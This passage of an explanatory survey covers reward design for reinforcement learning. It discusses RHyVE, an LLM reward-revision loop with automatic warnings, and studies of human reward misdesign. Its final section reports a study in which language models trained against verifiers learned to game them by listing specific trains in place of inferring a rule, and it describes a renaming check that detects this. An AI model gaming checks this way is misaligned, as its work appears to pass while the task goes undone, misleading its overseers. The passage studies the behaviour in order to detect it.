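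It was also easy to invent scores for these tasks. An objective such as "make the ant run forward as fast as possible" almost states the measure. If someone asks for coffee deliveries and forgets to mention meetings, the language model is likely to leave meetings out of both the reward and the score. Voting doesn't help with this, because analysers that all leave out meetings will agree on the same wrong answer. Voting does reduce independent mistakes. If three analysers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

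### When scores become informative

Even a good score can mislead when used too early in training. An agent that never gets near a cabinet will fail to open it under any reward, so its failures are little help in choosing the best reward. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies when comparing rewards by score becomes reliable.

RHyVE saves the agent at some point in training and makes one copy for each candidate reward. Each copy trains briefly with its own reward, and RHyVE then ranks the copies by the same measure of success. Because the copies all start from the same agent, differences in earlier experience cannot affect the ranking. RHyVE repeats the comparison and treats the result as informative if the same reward wins at least 75% of the time and its lead is clearly above 0.01.

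The next table shows results for three handwritten rewards on the cabinet-opening task, FrankaCabinet. A and B are two of the rewards, and a dash means the comparison was not informative.

| Updates before copying | Copies train for 50 updates | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | – | A | A |
| 1,500 | B | B | – | A |
| 2,000 | – | – | – | – |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings are unreliable early in training and become informative once the agent is competent enough. The first row of the table supports this, but the other rows support it less clearly. At 1,500 updates, the two shorter comparisons favour B and the longest favours A, although all three count as informative. At 2,000 updates, none of the comparisons passes the test.

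RHyVE uses these comparisons to decide whether to switch rewards during training. Over eight training runs on FrankaCabinet, Wu and colleagues tested whether it helps to begin with a short warm-up on a reward that is easier to learn from, instead of using a reward close to the true task throughout. The warm-up raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389, and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163.

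The peak result is uncertain because the warm-up did better in only five of the eight runs, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time (p = 0.305). Giving the simpler approach the extra computation that RHyVE uses for comparisons raised its peak to 0.339 but left its final score at 0.019, so the warm-up's clearest advantage is that it helps the agent keep what it has learned.

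These rewards were handwritten. With two sets of rewards written by language models, the same warm-up raised the peak from 0.145 to 0.207 for the first set and from 0.211 to 0.639 for the second. Wu and colleagues also let RHyVE choose the schedule on some runs and tested its choice on others. For the first set, the paper gives two different results for this test, 0.298 and 0.125, so the evidence that RHyVE chooses good schedules for generated rewards is weak.

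RHyVE still needs someone to supply the measure of success. It can show that a comparison is stable, but not that the measure covers everything the designer wants.

### Diagnosing a faulty reward

A low score shows that something went wrong without showing what. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat the problem as debugging. They read the rewards that a language model wrote for small grid puzzles and identified three kinds of failure:

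- **Reward flooding:** small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey-8×8, a larger version of the key-and-door puzzle, gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever is worth 2, twice as much as a goal reward of 1.
- **Misread interface:** the code misunderstands an action or a variable. For example, action 0 turns the agent to the left, but a program might treat it as a move.
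- **Weak shaping:** the hints are too small to guide learning. This was rare and hard to tell apart from ordinary training failure.

The method tries to repair such rewards in a loop.

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments, writes a reward function from a description of the task.
2. A PPO agent trains with this reward for 500 episodes.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops.
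4. Otherwise, the model receives its code, the agent's success rate and average reward, and any automatic warnings. It then revises the code.

After at most three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final reward. The warnings follow fixed rules.

| Warning | Average reward | Success rate | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
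| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Learning has stalled | Any | 10% to 70% | Over 1,000 episodes, with less than 5 points of improvement |

None of the rules detects a misread interface, and the third cannot apply after only 500 episodes. A reward that averages 0.3 with a 5% success rate also triggers no warning. However, regardless of what happened in training, every revision prompt includes a fixed list of common mistakes, such as adding a bonus on every step.

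The next table shows success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. "One-shot" means the model wrote the reward once and never revised it.

| Puzzle | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
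| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

(Three harder puzzles stayed below 8% with every method.)

The loop helped most on puzzles with clear stages that an agent rarely completes by chance. On LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a room without touching lava, the one-shot rewards lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. Revision recovered part of the loss, but the agent still did better with no added reward. The same was true of FourRooms. None of the rules compares the agent with one trained without the added reward, so they can't detect when that reward makes the agent worse.

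### How much the warnings contribute

The language model had more attempts at the revised rewards than at the one-shot rewards, it saw training results, and its revision prompts included the list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore ran controls that separate these advantages.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot, with extra training | 57.9% | 54.8% |
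| Revision using only success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Best of three independent one-shot rewards | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with the fixed list but no automatic warnings | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full method | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from the fixed list. Adding the automatic warnings raised success by another 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both differences could be due to chance.

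The paper's example supports this reading. In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first reward gave a small bonus for every step the agent held the key, a case of reward flooding. The agent succeeded 29% of the time, too often to trigger either of the first two warnings. The model removed the bonus anyway, and after two more revisions the final agent succeeded 99% of the time. If the rules used the success rates the paper reports, no warning appeared at any stage.

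Choosing the best of three rewards also worked well on DoorKey-8×8. Most one-shot rewards there either succeed or fail almost completely. If each has a 58.3% chance of working, at least one of the three would work about 93% of the time, which is close to the 92.3% success rate that Wang and colleagues measured.

In the strictest control, the one-shot model received the same complete interface description and list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested three language models on two puzzles, with ten runs each. In each run, the revised reward started from the same program as the one-shot reward.

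| Language model | Puzzle | One-shot | Revised | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

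Wang and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons, since each one could produce a difference by chance. None of the differences was statistically significant after the correction, but the test had little power. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four runs and left six unchanged. With only four changed runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, or 0.75 after the correction. The result therefore doesn't show that revision is useless, but it gives no good evidence that revision adds much once the first prompt is well written.

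In a further control, Haiku wrote two rewards, kept the better one and wrote two revisions of it without any automatic warnings. This control used the same number of model calls and training episodes as the full method. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 94.6% for the full method, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5%. These differences could also be due to chance.

The KeyCorridor results vary a lot between experiments. The full method reached 86.7% in the main test but 55.2% in a later five-run repeat. In another test with three runs per version, removing the rule for stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%, although this rule could never have applied. That drop must come from random variation, and it is larger than most of the effects the controls were designed to measure.

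Complete documentation seems to prevent invalid actions and undocumented variables in reward code almost entirely. In the strict comparison, every accepted reward passed an automatic check for both. Like an automated check of a reward machine's table, this check doesn't show whether the code describes the right task.

### False alarms

The reward-hacking warning can also make a good reward worse. Wang and colleagues tested the loop on two simulated running robots whose tasks have a continuous reward for moving well but no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of about 2,000, so it reported reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of its rewards.

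They replaced this rule with one that warns when the agent's reward stops rising or begins to fall. The false alarms stopped, but the results hardly improved. On HalfCheetah, the revised rewards scored 2,215 and the one-shot rewards 2,190. On Hopper, the revised rewards scored 472 and the one-shot rewards 485. Training for longer with the default reward gave 882, so the robot needed more practice, but the warnings kept attention on the reward.

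False alarms may occur on the grid puzzles too. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward-hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They suggest that the rule had prompted unnecessary revisions, which is plausible because an agent that has learned the first stages of a task can earn a high reward before it ever finishes the task. But the evidence is weak, because removing an inactive rule in the same three-run test changed success by 53 points.

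The rule only compares reward with success, so it gives no warning about a robot that crosses plants if both ignore plants.

### How people design rewards

People who write rewards by hand rely on similar feedback. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers that trained driving agents. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied with its driving.

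Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. Readers of the other nine could not have checked the task properly, even if the reward function was clear, because the same reward function can favour different behaviour under a different discount factor.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used computational experiments to confirm that a reward can be overfitted to the learning algorithm and its settings. Such a reward works with the algorithm the designer used for testing but less well with another. The researchers then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found overfitting there as well.

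The earlier coffee-spilling loop, with a different penalty, shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot gets 0.5 for fetching coffee, −0.35 for spilling it and 1 for delivering it. It can stay at the coffee machine, fetching and spilling coffee on alternate steps, or deliver the coffee three steps after fetching it. The table gives the returns, counted from the first fetch.

| Discount factor | Fetch and deliver | Fetch and spill forever |
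|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 1.47 | 7.71 |

A designer who tests this reward with a discount factor of 0.9 will see the robot deliver coffee and may conclude that the reward is correct, but anyone who reuses it with a discount factor of 0.99 will get a robot that spills coffee forever.

The experts that Booth and colleagues observed typically set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state. Booth and colleagues found that this habit leads people to write rewards that specify the wrong task. In the coffee example, each reward looks reasonable on its own, since fetching is good, spilling is bad and delivering is best. But a reinforcement-learning agent maximises the total reward over time, and the list of rewards doesn't show the total for the loop.

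This suggests that a person can understand every line of a reward program and still misjudge the behaviour it encourages, because that behaviour also depends on the environment and the discount factor.

### Whether people find mistakes by reading

Two small studies come closer to testing whether readers catch wrong reward code. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between reward functions to match another person's preferences. It used a small environment in which Booth and colleagues had found that practitioners struggle to design rewards. Participants saw only the reward functions in one condition and had help in others, such as a score for how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with the other person's.

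*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a more realistic exercise, in which 11 practitioners chose the weights of a reward themselves. Some could check their weights against 15 pairs of recorded trajectories, to see whether the trajectory an expert preferred in each pair got the higher total reward. This check can expose the coffee-spilling loop if one of the recordings contains it, without anyone having to predict the loop from the code.

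Neither study asked people to find a known mistake in a reward program. Choosing the better of two rewards is a different task, because a person can choose correctly without noticing that both are wrong. The studies also didn't compare a readable reward with an unreadable one, so they don't show whether readability helps people find mistakes or makes them less critical.

An experiment could test this directly by giving people the same objective as a reward machine, a formula, a Python program or a list of weights, and asking them to find any mistakes and say how confident they are. Some versions should contain a wrong line and others should omit a condition. The experiment would also need correct versions, to show how often people report mistakes that don't exist.

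The most direct evidence so far comes from published examples. The faulty speed penalty in Eureka's printed reward and the endless grasping loop in ARM-FM's robot-arm machine can both be found with simple arithmetic. The researchers published both without noting the mistakes. Experts can evidently overlook errors in short, readable rewards, though two examples don't show how often this happens.

### Passing a check without learning the rule

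Automatic checks become less reliable when a language model is trained to pass them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to infer a logical rule from examples. In a typical puzzle, some trains go east and others go west, and the rule might be that trains with a red car go east. A program called a verifier checks whether the model's answer gives the right direction for every train.

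Some models trained against verifiers listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. Such a list passes the check but doesn't classify new trains. Other answers looked like rules but still listed particular trains, such as "a train goes east if it has car 1 or car 2 or car 3", where each car belongs to one particular train.

To detect answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars but keep their colours and other properties. The renaming breaks a list but not a real rule. They also trained two identical models, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that renames the objects. The model trained with the ordinary verifier increasingly learned to use lists, while the other hardly did. This is good evidence that the ordinary verifier's weakness caused the behaviour, although all the tests used one kind of puzzle.

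A language model that writes rewards to satisfy a program could take a similar shortcut, although the study did not involve reward functions. A reward that listed the exact states in the demonstrations would perfectly separate those states from other recorded ones, which is why GRACE's test on held-out states matters. Such code could be easy to read and still fail when the robot entered a new building.

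Rearranging the office could expose some of these programs. A reward for visiting square (3,6) would stop working, unlike a reward for visiting the coffee machine. But a reward that ignored plants would pass in every layout unless someone had written the verifier to check for them.
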